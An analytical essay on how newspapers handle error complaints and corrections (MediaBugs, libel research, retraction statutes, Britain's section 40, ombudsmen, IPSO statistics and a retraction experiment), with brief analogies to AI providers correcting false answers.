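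### Did cheaper reporting bring more corrections?

The New York Times printed about one correction a day in 1982 and almost nine a day, 3,200 in all, in 2004. Between those years, it began publishing an email address and a toll-free phone number for reporting errors. A Slate columnist thought the new contact details explained the rise, disagreeing with the paper's public editor, who worried in 2007 that its misspelling of names was getting worse.

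The columnist may be right, but counts from two years more than two decades apart are weak evidence. The Times also enlarged its daily corrections slot at some point, according to ZNetwork, and its guidelines praise writers who volunteer corrections of their own work, as the American Press Institute notes. The paper may also have published more stories, or made more mistakes in them. Counts from just before and just after the phone line opened would be much more informative. The number of corrections had levelled off by 2011, when the paper published 3,500, according to iMediaEthics' *3,500 Corrections for NYTimes in 2011, says Public Editor* (2012).

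Elsewhere, corrections sometimes fell even though reporting errors was easy. *The Corrections* (Orloff, 2005) reports that the Boston Globe set up phone and email lines for reporting errors, but ran 1,031 corrections in 2004, about 200 fewer than the year before. The Toronto Star, which had a report-an-error link on its website by 2010, published 328 corrections that year, down from 512 in 2006 (Poynter, 2012). These papers may have been making fewer mistakes. The Globe was also telephoning sources to ask whether stories were accurate, which might have made reporters more careful.

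The number of corrections a newspaper publishes is hard to interpret because it depends on how many errors the paper makes, how many of them people report and how many of those it corrects. When corrections rose at Denver's Rocky Mountain News, its editor took the increase as a sign of more aggressive checking. The San Diego Union-Tribune had a smaller rise, but its reader representative worried about avoidable mistakes.

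The public editor of the Times wrote in 2012 that people told the paper it was wrong 14,000 times a year. Many of these complaints were not about real errors, though Daily Kos' *Fact Checking 101* counts them all as errors. In Nieman Reports' *21st Century Muckrakers*, Greg Brock, the editor in charge of corrections, describes people who asked him to correct an old wedding announcement because they had since divorced. The paper published about one correction for every four complaints, far better than the one in 33 that Maier found. The two figures are not directly comparable, since staff find some errors themselves and several readers may report the same one. Still, the Times had an editor whose job was to deal with complaints, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

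The Times still left some errors uncorrected. It would not publish a correction if it couldn't establish the truth. For that reason it let a doubtful detail in an obituary stand, although a researcher there thought the paper had probably got it wrong. Campbell (2012) complained in *Pardon the scoffing* that the paper obsessed over trivial lapses while ignoring repeated requests to fix a more serious error about a famous war photograph. A corrections desk can fix a misspelled name in a minute, but a dispute about the context of a photograph may take days and end in disagreement.

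### MediaBugs

Scott Rosenberg's MediaBugs tried to make it easier for people to report errors and harder for news outlets to ignore them. It opened to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2010, with a $335,000 grant from the Knight Foundation. Anyone could use its website to report an error in a news story, and others could comment or add evidence. MediaBugs then contacted the outlet and kept a public record of whether the error was under discussion, corrected, withdrawn or unresolved.

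The first two corrections MediaBugs obtained concerned the wrong location for a theatre event in the East Bay Express and the wrong police department in a TechCrunch story. Readers had pointed out both mistakes in comments under the articles days earlier, according to Rosenberg (2010), in *MediaBugs Helps Correct Errors Ignored in Comments*. The managing editor of the Express replied that the paper had forgotten about the error, not ignored it. Posting a comment takes a reader almost no effort, but neither outlet had to act on it. Both acted once somebody contacted them directly and asked for an answer.

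MediaBugs surveyed 28 Bay Area news outlets and found that three quarters had no link on their home or article pages for reporting errors (Rosenberg, 2010, *MediaBugs report on Bay Area corrections flunks most news sites*). The Columbia Journalism Review describes how Rosenberg tried to report an error to the Wall Street Journal by email, in a comment and by phone, and got no response. The Journal fixed the article after his blog post about the episode spread among journalists, but it never added a correction notice.

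MediaBugs extended its service to the whole United States in October 2010 but did not attract many more users. According to the Knight Foundation's *Experiments in Media Innovation* (2012), people had filed 162 errors by March 2012, about seven a month, and monthly visitors had dropped from nearly 3,000 to under 1,000. Fewer than ten organisations had put its reporting tool on their own sites. The project was still running when the Knight Foundation published its review, but it had not become the standard Rosenberg wanted.

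Rosenberg told Poynter in 2010 that editors had responded well to individual reports. However, they declined to adopt the system. Some thought their existing corrections process was enough, and others did not want an outside website to come between them and their readers. Rosenberg promoted the system as a way to save editors the time they spent searching comments and social media for errors, but few newsrooms had been doing so. In *'There's No Problem!' Newsrooms in Denial About Rampant Errors* (2011), he also blamed denial, overwork and pride.

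Readers had little reason to use it either. They had to know about a separate website and visit it, which Rosenberg acknowledged to Nieman Lab was a limiting factor. Because so few people visited, an unresolved error listed there can't have embarrassed an outlet much. MediaBugs is therefore a poor test of whether public complaint logs work when many people read them. An independent log of AI errors would face the same problem unless journalists, regulators or large customers paid attention to it.

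The Report an Error Alliance, a campaign that grew out of the project, asked outlets only to put an error-reporting link on every page, in whatever form they liked. By 2012 it had nine members, including the Washington Post and the Toronto Star. Each member kept control over what happened to the reports.

### Looking for errors instead of waiting for complaints

By sending questionnaires to his sources, Maier learned of errors that nine in ten of them had never reported. A few news organisations also went looking for errors. According to Solomon, the Chicago Tribune hired a retired editor to search the paper for mistakes and record them by type. In one year, about two thirds of the errors in its obituaries concerned the names of the dead or their survivors, or the date or time of the memorial service, so the staff knew which details to double-check.

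In 2008, National Public Radio adopted a vigorous policy of finding and correcting its mistakes. Maier reports that it then posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. This sudden jump is better evidence than the slow rise at the Times, because a broadcaster's output and error rate are unlikely to change so much in a month. But the policy covered both finding errors and correcting them, so the figures do not separate the effects of the two.

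AI providers could also check a sample of their products' answers without waiting for anyone to complain. A newspaper can usually ask someone named in a story whether it is right. An answer about blood tests or tax law names no such person, so the provider would have to pay people who know the subject to check it.

None of these studies randomly varied how much effort it took to complain, so none can isolate the effect of that effort on corrections. A provider could do so by putting a prominent report button on answers about a randomly chosen half of a set of topics. It could later compare how many false answers it had fixed in each half, since more reports would not necessarily mean more corrections.

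## Interviews and court records on libel: how liability affected corrections

Most people in Maier's surveys had a minor error to complain about and no means of threatening the paper. A libel (a false published statement that damages someone's reputation) is more serious, and its subject can sue. Research on American libel suits suggests that the threat of a lawsuit sometimes led to fewer corrections, even though it made complaints riskier to ignore, because a publisher that expected to end up in court had reasons not to admit a mistake.

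### What people who sued had wanted

The main evidence comes from the Iowa Libel Research Project, which three University of Iowa professors began in the 1980s. In *The Economics of Libel*, Bezanson, Cranberg and Soloski report that they analysed virtually every American defamation case with a reported court decision between 1974 and mid-1984, except claims that the courts did not take seriously. They also interviewed 164 people who had sued the media for libel, and staff at 67 news organisations.

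Nearly all of the plaintiffs said they were most upset that the story was false. When asked what the outlet could have done immediately after publication to satisfy them, nearly three-quarters named a retraction, correction or apology, and fewer than 4% said that only money would have been enough. Nearly three-quarters contacted the outlet before suing, either themselves or through a lawyer, mostly within two days of publication. Nearly all of those who did so asked for a retraction, correction or apology, and in roughly 20% of cases they got one.

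Plaintiffs' aims had changed by the time they went to court. About 20% said they were suing to recover financial losses, and about half said they wanted to punish the outlet or deter it from doing it again. Most said the outlet's manner had angered them as well as its refusal, and the editors largely agreed that newspapers treated complainants badly. One newsman compared complaining to a newspaper with taking sour milk back to a grocer, except that "you're lucky if they don't pour it on your head". Editors also described complaint procedures that the reporters and receptionists who took the calls had never heard of. The person who had written or edited a disputed story often checked the complaint about it.

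The 20% figure covers only people who sued, so it leaves out anyone who was satisfied with a correction. It therefore does not measure how often outlets corrected libels. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people complain and outlets correct half of the stories. If 5% of the people who got a correction sue, along with 20% of those who were refused one, there will be 125 plaintiffs. Only 25 of them (20%) will have got a correction, even though outlets corrected 50% of the stories.

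Bezanson and colleagues judged that most of the reported suits were insubstantial, because the falsehood was a technicality or did little harm compared with facts that people already knew. An outlet may have had good grounds for refusing to correct such a story. But the researchers also thought that up to half of the plaintiffs who sued after receiving a correction had reason to be dissatisfied with it.

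### Plain errors and errors of implication

Soloski later took a kinder view of newsrooms, telling Poynter (2022) that the news media are "really good and prompt at fixing factual errors" but reluctant to fix errors of implication or suggestion, which he said are the ones that lead people to sue. The article's author sells software for managing corrections, but Soloski's remark does little to promote it.

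The first half of this claim is hard to reconcile with Maier's survey, in which sources said they had reported 130 flawed stories to ten newspapers, which corrected four of them. Soloski gave no figures, and he may have been thinking of errors serious enough to involve a lawyer, whereas most of the errors in Maier's survey were minor. The second half has more support, since Nadel also observes in *Refining the Doctrine of New York Times v. Sullivan* that most alleged press errors concern interpretation, implication or facts that are very difficult to establish.

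The Bournemouth Echo's Facebook post about underpaid workers paired an accurate headline with a genuine photograph, so the paper could deny that it had published anything untrue. This makes misleading pairings like this one harder to get corrected. An AI answer can mislead in the same way by placing a person's name next to someone else's offence. But Google's AI Overviews made a plain factual error when it attributed a lawsuit to Wolf River Electric, and Soloski would expect a newspaper to fix that kind of error promptly.

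### Who paid for the lawsuits

Suing was cheap for most plaintiffs. More than two-thirds of those with seriously pursued claims had a lawyer on some form of contingency arrangement, in which the lawyer takes a share of any winnings instead of charging by the hour. Plaintiffs' total costs averaged less than $10,000, and 16% paid nothing. Defending a suit may have cost as much as $95,000 on average.

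Fewer than 10% of seriously litigated claims succeeded, and the average award was about $20,000. Another 10% to 15% of suits ended in paid settlements that averaged $7,000. An outlet could therefore expect to pay plaintiffs about $3,000 per suit, a small fraction of what it might spend on lawyers. Nadel cites an estimate that litigation accounts for about 80% of the cost of libel suits. These averages imply a larger share, perhaps because they give little weight to the occasional enormous award.

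News companies still win most of these cases. *The Empirical Reality of Contemporary Libel Litigation*, from the Media Law Resource Center, collected data from major companies on 246 cases since 2009 and found that the companies won 75% of the motions that could end a case before trial.

Ignoring a complaint was expensive because of legal defence costs rather than damages. A correction takes a few lines of type and some checking, and preventing even one lawsuit might save a newspaper $95,000. If the plaintiffs were truthful about what would have satisfied them, outlets that refused valid requests acted against their own financial interests. Bezanson and colleagues concluded that money explained little of either side's behaviour.

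### Why the threat of a lawsuit could discourage a correction

One newspaper's lawyer told the Iowa researchers that editors constantly face financial and political pressure to tone stories down, and that they reflexively resist it. A legal threat makes them resist harder, so they may mistake a justified complaint for another attempt at intimidation.

In *Principle and Interest in Libel Law After New York Times*, Cass noticed the same contrast. Most outlets were willing to publish corrections when nobody was threatening to sue, but many refused any compromise once somebody did. Libel defendants settled between a half and a sixth as often as injury defendants generally. Cass considered this evidence inconclusive but offered an economic explanation.

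In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court made it much harder for public officials to win libel suits by requiring them to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court later extended the rule to other public figures. Before 1964, losing a libel case showed only that a newspaper had made a mistake, and readers expect some mistakes. After the ruling, losing to a public figure implied that the paper had lied or didn't care about the truth. Such a verdict can drive away readers, good reporters and reliable sources, so an outlet will spend far more than the likely damages to avoid it. An outlet that expects many suits also gains by never settling, because this discourages weak claims.

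In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the fear of being found out makes an outlet more accurate, but in Cass's account the same fear makes an outlet defend a story it has already printed.

Plaintiffs wanted someone to establish that the story was false, but trials mostly examined whether the publisher was at fault. An outlet could therefore win without showing that its story was true. Nadel gives the example of former Israeli defence minister Ariel Sharon's suit against Time magazine. Time spent $5 million to show that it had not acted with malice, and ended up making the concession that Nadel thinks it should have made at the start. Nadel adds that most of an outlet's audience will probably mistake such a win for proof that the story was right.

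Nadel proposed to change this with two rules. A publisher that wanted to rely on the actual malice defence would first have to admit in its court papers that it had made an error, or at least was uncertain. In return, a plaintiff who could not prove that an uncorrected statement was false would have to pay the publisher's legal fees. Nadel acknowledges that under the first rule, a newspaper that could not afford to prove a true story would have to claim doubts it did not have.

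#### Records and corrections as evidence

Almost none of the newspapers in the Iowa project had written procedures for handling complaints, and some avoided them on legal advice. One editor's lawyer said staff should routinely destroy outdated internal memos, including sober critiques of published stories. The advice made legal sense because such a memo might show in court that somebody at the paper had doubts. But destroying the memos also made it harder for the paper to learn from its errors, which the Chicago Tribune did by keeping a record of its own.

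An AI provider needs complaint records even more than a newspaper does, because it may have to compare many complaints to see that they concern the same fault. But a court could also use those records to determine when the provider first knew about a false statement, so a lawyer might advise the provider to collect less feedback or keep it for a shorter time. The Iowa interviews show that newspapers received such advice, but they don't show whether AI providers have.

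A correction can itself expose a publisher to liability. In 2014 Rolling Stone published an article about an alleged rape at the University of Virginia, and Nicole Eramo, an administrator there, sued. According to *Eramo v. Rolling Stone*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the jury found that the magazine had not acted with actual malice when it posted the article online. But the magazine later added an editor's note at the top of the page, and the jury treated this as publishing the article a second time. The jury held Rolling Stone liable only for the second publication, and held the reporter liable for her own part. The case later settled.

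In *The Republication Quandary*, a talk for other media lawyers, the magazine's lawyer argued that because of the verdict, publishers "now take care" when they try to alert readers to errors with a correction or a note (McNamara, 2017). McNamara had just lost the case, and one jury's verdict does not bind other courts. The worry is still reasonable, since a publisher that corrects a story shows that it knows something is wrong with it.

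Leaving an error uncorrected may carry less risk. In January 2020, a New York appeals court ruled on a case in which a television station had misidentified a teacher. The court held that a news organisation cannot be liable for failing to issue a timely correction, according to *Outcome of NY defamation case could impose unrealistic burdens on media*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A publisher that looked only at these two cases would conclude that doing nothing was safer.

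The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reasons for a Duty to Correct Libelous Materials You Posted* argues for the opposite rule. It compares two reporters who each accuse the wrong teacher. One hears a voicemail with convincing evidence of the mistake just before posting the story, and the other hears it just after. The first is probably liable for posting the story anyway. The second, who has the same knowledge, does the same harm by leaving the story up and could prevent it about as easily. Such a duty should not deter reporters from publishing stories they believe, because it would apply only after somebody had sent specific, credible evidence. Publishers would get a few more requests on top of the many they already handle. The post adds that a correction should not restart the period in which the subject can sue, so that publishers are penalized less for correcting.

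#### Publishing less instead of correcting more

Liability can also make an outlet drop true stories. Renas, Hartmann and Walker, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Chilling Effect*, tested this in early 1986 by writing to the managing editors of all 1,688 American daily newspapers. They described four items about public officials, such as a report of a council meeting where someone called the mayor a slumlord. Editors rated their willingness to publish each item from 0 to 10 under three legal rules: actual malice, negligence (the publisher is liable if it was careless) and strict liability (the publisher is liable for a false statement even if it was careful).

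Depending on the item, between 23% and 34% of editors gave a different rating under negligence than under actual malice, and between 36% and 50% did so under strict liability. The share who were absolutely willing to publish was 14 to 29 percentage points lower under strict liability than under actual malice. Only 206 editors, or 12%, sent usable replies, those who feared lawsuits had a motive to exaggerate, and all were predicting how they would handle imaginary stories. Even so, the results fit Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez's theory that an outlet that fears exposure will publish less.

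Strict liability for every false answer might likewise lead AI providers to block answers about named people instead of making them more accurate. Liability that begins only after specific notice, as The Volokh Conspiracy recommends, would give providers less reason to block subjects nobody has complained about.

### Laws that reward a prompt correction

Retraction statutes in many American states limit the damages a publisher may have to pay if it corrects a story in time. Iowa's is more than a century old. Under Iowa Code's *Libel — retraction — actual damages* (2020), a plaintiff can recover only actual damages, meaning compensation for the harm suffered, if the publisher shows that it printed the libel through misinformation or mistake. The limit no longer applies if the publisher refuses a retraction demand that specifies which statements are libellous.

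Iowa Code's *Retraction — actual, special, and exemplary damages* (2020) gives the publisher two weeks to print a retraction or correction in as conspicuous a place and type as the original. A broadcaster has to air one at an equally favourable time. If they don't, the plaintiff can also seek exemplary damages, which punish the defendant. Even a prompt correction doesn't protect the publisher from these damages unless the publisher shows that it acted in good faith, without malice and under a mistake about the facts.

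Other states have different rules. The 2012 text of Minnesota's *Damages for Libel* statute gives a newspaper one week to print its retraction, on the same page as the libel and under the heading "RETRACTION" in type of at least 18 points. Hudson's *Retraction* (2009) counts 33 states with retraction statutes, with deadlines from 48 hours to three weeks.

These laws address several problems from the Iowa interviews. A demand that identifies the false statements is easier to check than an angry phone call. The deadline gives an editor a reason to reply, and the rule on prominence prevents the paper from hiding its correction on an inside page. However, the statutes limit only damages, which are a small part of the cost of a typical suit. A newspaper saves much more if a correction satisfies the complainant and prevents a suit, which can happen without a statute. This may be why outlets refused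 so many of the Iowa plaintiffs even though many of these laws were probably already in force.

The Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, a model law from 1993, tried to go further. *Model defamation reform slow to catch on* (Tannenbaum, 2003) explains that under the act, anybody who wants to sue must first ask for a correction and be willing to supply evidence that the statement is false. People who wait more than 90 days after publication to ask can recover only provable economic losses. The publisher has 45 days to respond, and its correction must be as prominent as the original and aimed at the same audience. If the case still goes to trial, the plaintiff can't use the correction as evidence against the publisher, which can use it only to show that the damage was smaller. A rule like this would remove much of publishers' fear that an apology will be used against them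 in court.

By 2003, only North Dakota had adopted the model law, and only one case under it had produced a reported appeal decision. A media lawyer in the state said he and his clients had used the law many times since 1995, and that it seemed to deter unnecessary lawsuits. But he had lobbied for it, and he admitted that people in North Dakota do not sue much anyway.

Some critics of the model law thought it unfair that plaintiffs could lose their claim to damages for a ruined reputation. Others feared that managers would rush to retract true stories to avoid being sued, harming the reporters who wrote them. Mistaken complaints pose the same danger in the worked example.

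AI answers fit these statutes poorly. Iowa's law covers newspapers, free newspapers, shopping guides, radio and television. The Digital Media Law Project's *Correcting or Retracting Your Work After Publication* notes that most of the statutes predate the internet and that it is unclear whether many apply online. A legislature that wanted the same incentive for AI providers would have to decide what counts as an equally prominent correction in a private conversation. It might, for example, require the provider to stop repeating the false statement and to notify the users who received it.

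### Shifting legal costs

In Poynter's account of the Iowa project, 83% of the plaintiffs said they would have been interested in an alternative to going to court. *Media Libel Litigation* (Wissler, 1990) describes the voluntary programme the researchers then designed for resolving libel disputes. Britain later considered a way to make publishers offer something similar.

In 2011 the British government set up an inquiry under the judge Brian Leveson after journalists at the News of the World hacked people's phones. His report of November 2012 recommended a new press regulator with a cheap arbitration service, where a neutral person would decide disputes instead of a court. Publishers would join voluntarily, but Leveson wanted to give them an incentive. In English courts the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs. Parallel Parliament's *Leveson Inquiry Debate* (2012) quotes his reasoning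 that a publisher outside the scheme would be depriving people of quick, low-cost arbitration, and that the courts could take this into account when deciding who should pay.

Section 40 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013* put this idea into law. Courts would not normally order a publisher that belonged to an approved regulator to pay the other side's costs, even if it lost. They would normally order a publisher to pay those costs, even if it won, if it could have joined an approved regulator but had not. Courts could depart from either rule if arbitration could not have resolved the dispute or if a different order was "just and equitable in all the circumstances".

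Section 40 would have made it much cheaper and less risky for someone with little money to press a complaint against most newspapers. But its effect on corrections would have been indirect, because it would have rewarded publishers for joining a regulator, whereas Iowa's law rewards them for correcting the story. A newspaper outside the scheme that corrected its errors promptly would have started from the same position in court as one that never corrected them.

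No government brought section 40 into force. By 2018 only one regulator, IMPRESS, was recognised. IPSO, which covered over 95% of national newspapers by circulation, did not intend to apply for recognition, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Consultation on the Leveson Inquiry and Its Implementation* (2018). Almost the whole national press would therefore have faced the section's adverse costs rule. The government decided in March 2018 to repeal the section, partly because it could discourage investigative journalism. In the consultation, 79% of responses favoured full repeal and 7% favoured bringing the section fully into force, but newspapers had urged their readers to respond, and the government warned that the figures did not represent the public. The *Media Act 2024* removed section 40 on 24 July 2024.

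Publishers objected most to having to pay legal costs after winning a case. The News Media Association's *Media Bill* (2024), a briefing from the industry's trade body, argues that a newspaper could prove its story was true and in the public interest and still have to pay the legal costs of the person who sued it. Rich people could use this to punish reporting they disliked. Newspapers could avoid it only by joining a state-backed regulator, which the association regarded as close to licensing the press. It estimated the cost to newspapers at £100 million a year.

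Supporters of section 40 replied that this left out the exceptions. Whitmey (2024), in *Leveson*, points out that a judge could have refused to award costs to someone who brought a baseless claim. Whitmey also obtained a 2016 email in which a government official put the extra cost to the press at £12 million to £40 million a year and warned ministers not to rely much on the figure. Whitmey considers even this too high, because it assumed that hardly any publishers would join a recognised regulator and that judges would never use their discretion. Among free-expression groups, Reporters Without Borders and English PEN wanted section 40 repealed, while ARTICLE 19 called the loss of the incentives a blow to press accountability.

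Whitmey is right that the Act did not require newspapers to pay in every case they won, but a judge would have applied the exceptions only after publication. The editor of a small paper deciding whether to print an accusation against a wealthy businessman could not have known whether a court would find it "just and equitable" to spare the paper. Publishers estimated that winning a straightforward libel trial could have cost more than £1 million once both sides' lawyers had been paid. The chance of a single £1 million bill matters more to such an editor than the dispute over the £100 million.

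The government could also have brought in only the half of section 40 that protected members of a recognised regulator. This would have rewarded publishers that offered cheap arbitration without penalising the rest. The official estimated in the email that it would save the press £800,000 to £1.6 million a year if 20% of the press joined such a regulator. The News Media Association opposed a similar proposal in 2024, arguing that the state should not give publishers any incentive to join a state-backed regulator.

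## Ombudsmen, press councils and reputation: records and experiments

Someone with a grievance against a newspaper can take it, free of charge, to an ombudsman inside the paper or a press council outside it instead of going to court. But an ombudsman or council that can't order a correction has to embarrass the paper into making one, and this works only if leaving an error alone hurts the paper's reputation more than admitting it. The experimental evidence suggests that leaving the error alone often does no more harm than admitting it.

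### The Guardian's readers' editor

A news ombudsman judges complaints against the paper that pays their salary, so they need some protection from the people they criticise. The Guardian's ombudsman is its readers' editor. The paper's *Readers' editor terms of reference* (2009) set an initial term of two years, during which only a vote of the Scott Trust, the paper's owner, could remove the readers' editor. According to Press Gazette, the Trust also appoints the readers' editor, who reports to it.

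Under the 2009 terms, the readers' editor could attend news conferences and require the editor to make staff co-operate promptly. Colleagues could check the readers' editor's column for facts, spelling and style but could not veto its content. The most valuable power was to decide, after consulting the editor or managing editor, whether and when the paper would publish a correction or apology.

The readers' editor could not, however, order a correction that might harm the paper's defence in an actual or possible lawsuit. A threat to sue could therefore take a complaint away from the person best placed to settle it quickly, even though most of the Iowa plaintiffs said they had wanted a quick correction.

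The Guardian's first readers' editor, Ian Mayes, handled 90,000 complaints and 14,000 corrections in ten years, Press Gazette reported. In the year to March 2015, the paper received nearly 30,000 complaints and published 2,604 corrections, according to iMediaEthics' *30,000 complaints to Guardian in 12 months, 2,604 corrections*. Compared with Mayes's yearly average, complaints had more than tripled while corrections had nearly doubled, so the paper went from one correction for about every six complaints to one for every eleven or twelve. Making it easier to complain could have this effect, by bringing in more complaints that were mistaken or not about errors. Chris Elliott, the readers' editor in 2015, warned that published corrections were not an accurate count of the paper's errors, or even of its amendments.

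Full Fact's *Guardian Readers' Editor criticises paper's numeracy in reporting* says that Elliott also tried to prevent errors by arranging three training sessions with outside statisticians, because Guardian journalists kept getting numbers wrong, but the problem persisted. Correcting one sentence at a time doesn't remove a newsroom's weakness with numbers or a behavioural error in a chatbot.

### The posts that two American papers abolished

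The New York Times created its public editor in 2003, after the Jayson Blair scandal. The paper protected the post's independence as carefully as the Guardian did but gave it no comparable power over corrections. For *The Public Editor's Club at The New York Times*, Robinson (2017) interviewed all six people who held the job. Daniel Okrent, the first, insisted on a non-renewable term so that readers would know he was not trying to keep his job. Clark Hoyt reported to nobody, and the Times could dismiss him only for doing no work or for breaking its ethics guidelines.

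Public editors at the New York Times could question anyone at the paper and publish their conclusions in it, but staff did not have to agree with them. Arthur Brisbane spent hours with a reporter and two editors over a 2011 story about natural gas, and they conceded nothing. The editors replied in print that his column had many of its facts wrong, and the reporter thought Brisbane had made up his mind before they met. Brisbane compared the Times's dealings with its public editor to litigation.

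Access to the public editor was also less equal than it looked. Okrent admitted that "you respond to the person who makes the most noise". Wealthy institutions could hire crisis management firms, and one company sent him a 200-page binder about what was wrong with an article. Ordinary readers who sent an email had to compete with such efforts for attention, and by Margaret Sullivan's time as public editor about 500 messages arrived each week.

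The Times abolished its public editor post in May 2017. The publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., argued in a memo reproduced in Nieman Lab's *The New York Times is eliminating the position of public editor* (2017) that readers and social media followers had become "a modern watchdog", more vigilant than one person could be. The paper would open most of its articles to comments, up from 10%, and a new Reader Center would deal with the public. Money may also have mattered, since the decision came amid job cuts, as Fox Business' *Among the job cuts at The New York Times, the public editor* notes.

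Sullivan replied that a public editor can almost always "get a real answer out of management". She had the better argument. Thousands of commenters will spot more errors than one public editor, but nobody has to answer them, as MediaBugs found. Losing the public editor may have mattered little for plain factual errors, because the Times kept a standards editor whose team investigated correction requests. It probably mattered more in disputes like Brisbane's, where the editors saw nothing to correct.

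The Washington Post had replaced its ombudsman in 2013, after about 40 years, with a reader representative who worked for the paper and reported to its editorial page editor (UPI, 2013). The publisher gave much the same reason as Sulzberger later would, that the public now monitored reporters constantly. The last ombudsman, Patrick Pexton, had predicted the end of the position two weeks before he left. In a column quoted by the journalism magazine AJR, he blamed cost-cutting and technology, and also thought that a financially weaker paper was "even more sensitive to criticism". Media Matters' *New Washington Post Reader Representative Hire Shows Reduced Role Is New Normal* (2014) reports that the first reader representative worked part-time and left within a year.

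Contracts protected these ombudsmen from dismissal, but nothing protected the post once a contract ran out. An AI provider's internal ombudsman would be in the same position unless someone outside management controlled the appointment, as the Scott Trust does at the Guardian.

It is also unclear how much newspapers lost when they cut these positions, because the evidence that ombudsmen increase corrections is weak. It consists largely of counts from single papers and the recollections of former ombudsmen. The Post had employed ombudsmen for decades when Andrew Alexander found its backlog of correction requests, though his columns may have sped up corrections afterwards. A fair test would use Maier's survey method to compare similar papers with and without an ombudsman. Even then, papers that already cared about accuracy might be more likely to appoint one.

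### Press councils

A press council judges complaints against many publishers. The British press industry set up its own council, the regulator IPSO, whose complaint figures look very different depending on who presents them. The counts below come from the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026). The panel, which decides whether press regulators meet the standards set after the Leveson inquiry, is a critic of IPSO.

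| Year | Complaints rejected or assessed | Investigated | Upheld | Upheld, as a share of those investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,876 | 364 | 52 | 14% |
| 2024 | 6,524 | 307 | 43 | 14% |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 364 | 53 | 15% |

IPSO upheld fewer than 1% of complaints in each year. Many people complain about the same article, so the low rate doesn't mean that the rest were valid complaints that IPSO turned away. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* reports that The Spectator drew 469 complaints about seven articles. Another 123 people complained about one Mail on Sunday front page that IPSO did not find misleading.

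IPSO prefers to say that 68% of its investigations in 2025 ended favourably for the complainant. It appears to have added the 53 upheld complaints to the 193 that the publisher and complainant resolved between themselves, and divided the total by 364. This counts every settlement as a success and leaves out complaints that IPSO did not investigate. Sparkes and Chivers (2026), who wrote *Untrusted and unaccountable* for Hacked Off, a group that campaigns for tougher press regulation, suspect that many people settle because the process has worn them out. They report that IPSO dismissed 3,785 complaints at the first stage in 2025 without publishing its reasons. Without an independent check of a sample of those complaints, readers cannot tell from either the 1% or the 68% figure how often a person with a valid complaint gets a remedy.

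Complaining to IPSO is free but takes effort. Complainants must outline their concerns in writing with reference to the Editors' Code, normally within four months of publication (IPSO, 2024). Complaints that raised a possible breach took an average of 81 days in 2025, according to Press Gazette, and Sparkes and Chivers put the wait for a formal ruling at five to six months. Almost a thousand complainants gave up that year, only 56 of them after an investigation had begun. Some may have lost interest or got what they wanted from the paper directly, but the others suggest that a free channel can still take a lot of time and effort to use.

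The Press Recognition Panel objects to a recent rule change that lets IPSO reject more complaints without writing to explain why. The change saves IPSO staff time, but a person who gets no explanation can't correct a misunderstanding or tell whether an appeal is worthwhile.

A publisher that loses a complaint has to print a correction, as the Bournemouth Echo did for Think Signs, but IPSO can't make it apologise. IPSO has never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation, its procedure for serious or repeated failures. Informal pressure sometimes works. After concerns about a freelance journalist's articles on the war in Gaza, the Jewish Chronicle quickly removed them and apologised, and IPSO worked with the paper afterwards. But the Telegraph titles breached the code 12 times in 2025, more than any other newsbrand, and the prospect of printing only a few corrections may not deter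 a paper much.

One of the Telegraph's errors was a front-page claim that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant. IPSO upheld separate complaints about that article, a Telegraph comment piece that repeated the figure, and the Daily Mail's version. A ruling against one article did not automatically correct the others. A complaints body for AI that ruled on one answer at a time would have to handle many more repeats of the same error.

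Publishers can also stay out of IPSO, as the Guardian, the Financial Times and The Independent have. The New York Times's refusal to co-operate did much more damage to the US National News Council, which operated from 1973 to 1984. The council investigated complaints about national news organisations, but its only sanction was publicity. Many other outlets gave its findings little or no coverage, and the foundations that funded it could not make up for the industry's lack of support. IPSO has avoided the coverage problem because its members agree by contract to publish its rulings. A council for AI providers would need a similar agreement, and providers would have less reason to sign the more they had to lose.

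### What a retraction costs an outlet

Editors who deal with ombudsmen and press councils are usually reluctant to admit mistakes. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) tested whether that reluctance is justified. They showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed containing a false Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) story that a Canadian had gone abroad and become an ISIS executioner. The CBC and the New York Times had both published, and later retracted, stories based on this man's claims.

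The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a second feed. The feed contained a CBC retraction, a third party's tweet questioning the story, both (in either order), or neither. The table shows the differences from people who saw neither, measured on four-point scales.

| Second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction only | +0.86 | −0.11 |
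| Criticism only | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then criticism | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Criticism, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction worked very well as a correction. Of the people who saw neither message, 63% thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw only the criticism and 19% of those who saw only the retraction. The retraction made beliefs more accurate by 0.91 standard deviations and reduced trust by only 0.12. These respondents were far more forgiving than the readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, although trust fell most among people who had trusted the media most, whom an outlet most needs to keep.

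Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, says in News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma*, an article by his co-author Dan Gillmor, that if someone else points out the error, "you're going to take the hit anyway". The figures only partly support this. An outlet that stayed silent when a critic questioned its story lost 0.06 points of trust, but one that was criticised and also retracted lost 0.14 or 0.17. Retracting before the critic spoke up had no measurable benefit. In every version of the experiment, outlets kept more trust by staying silent than by retracting.

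That conclusion depends on how mild the criticism was. The CBC's tweet admitted that its reporting had fallen short, whereas the critic only asked why it had relied on such a source. A critic with proof would probably have done more damage to an outlet that stayed silent. The experiment also used one story and an outlet that few Americans follow. It measured trust straight afterwards, so it can't show whether a record of honest corrections builds trust over several years.

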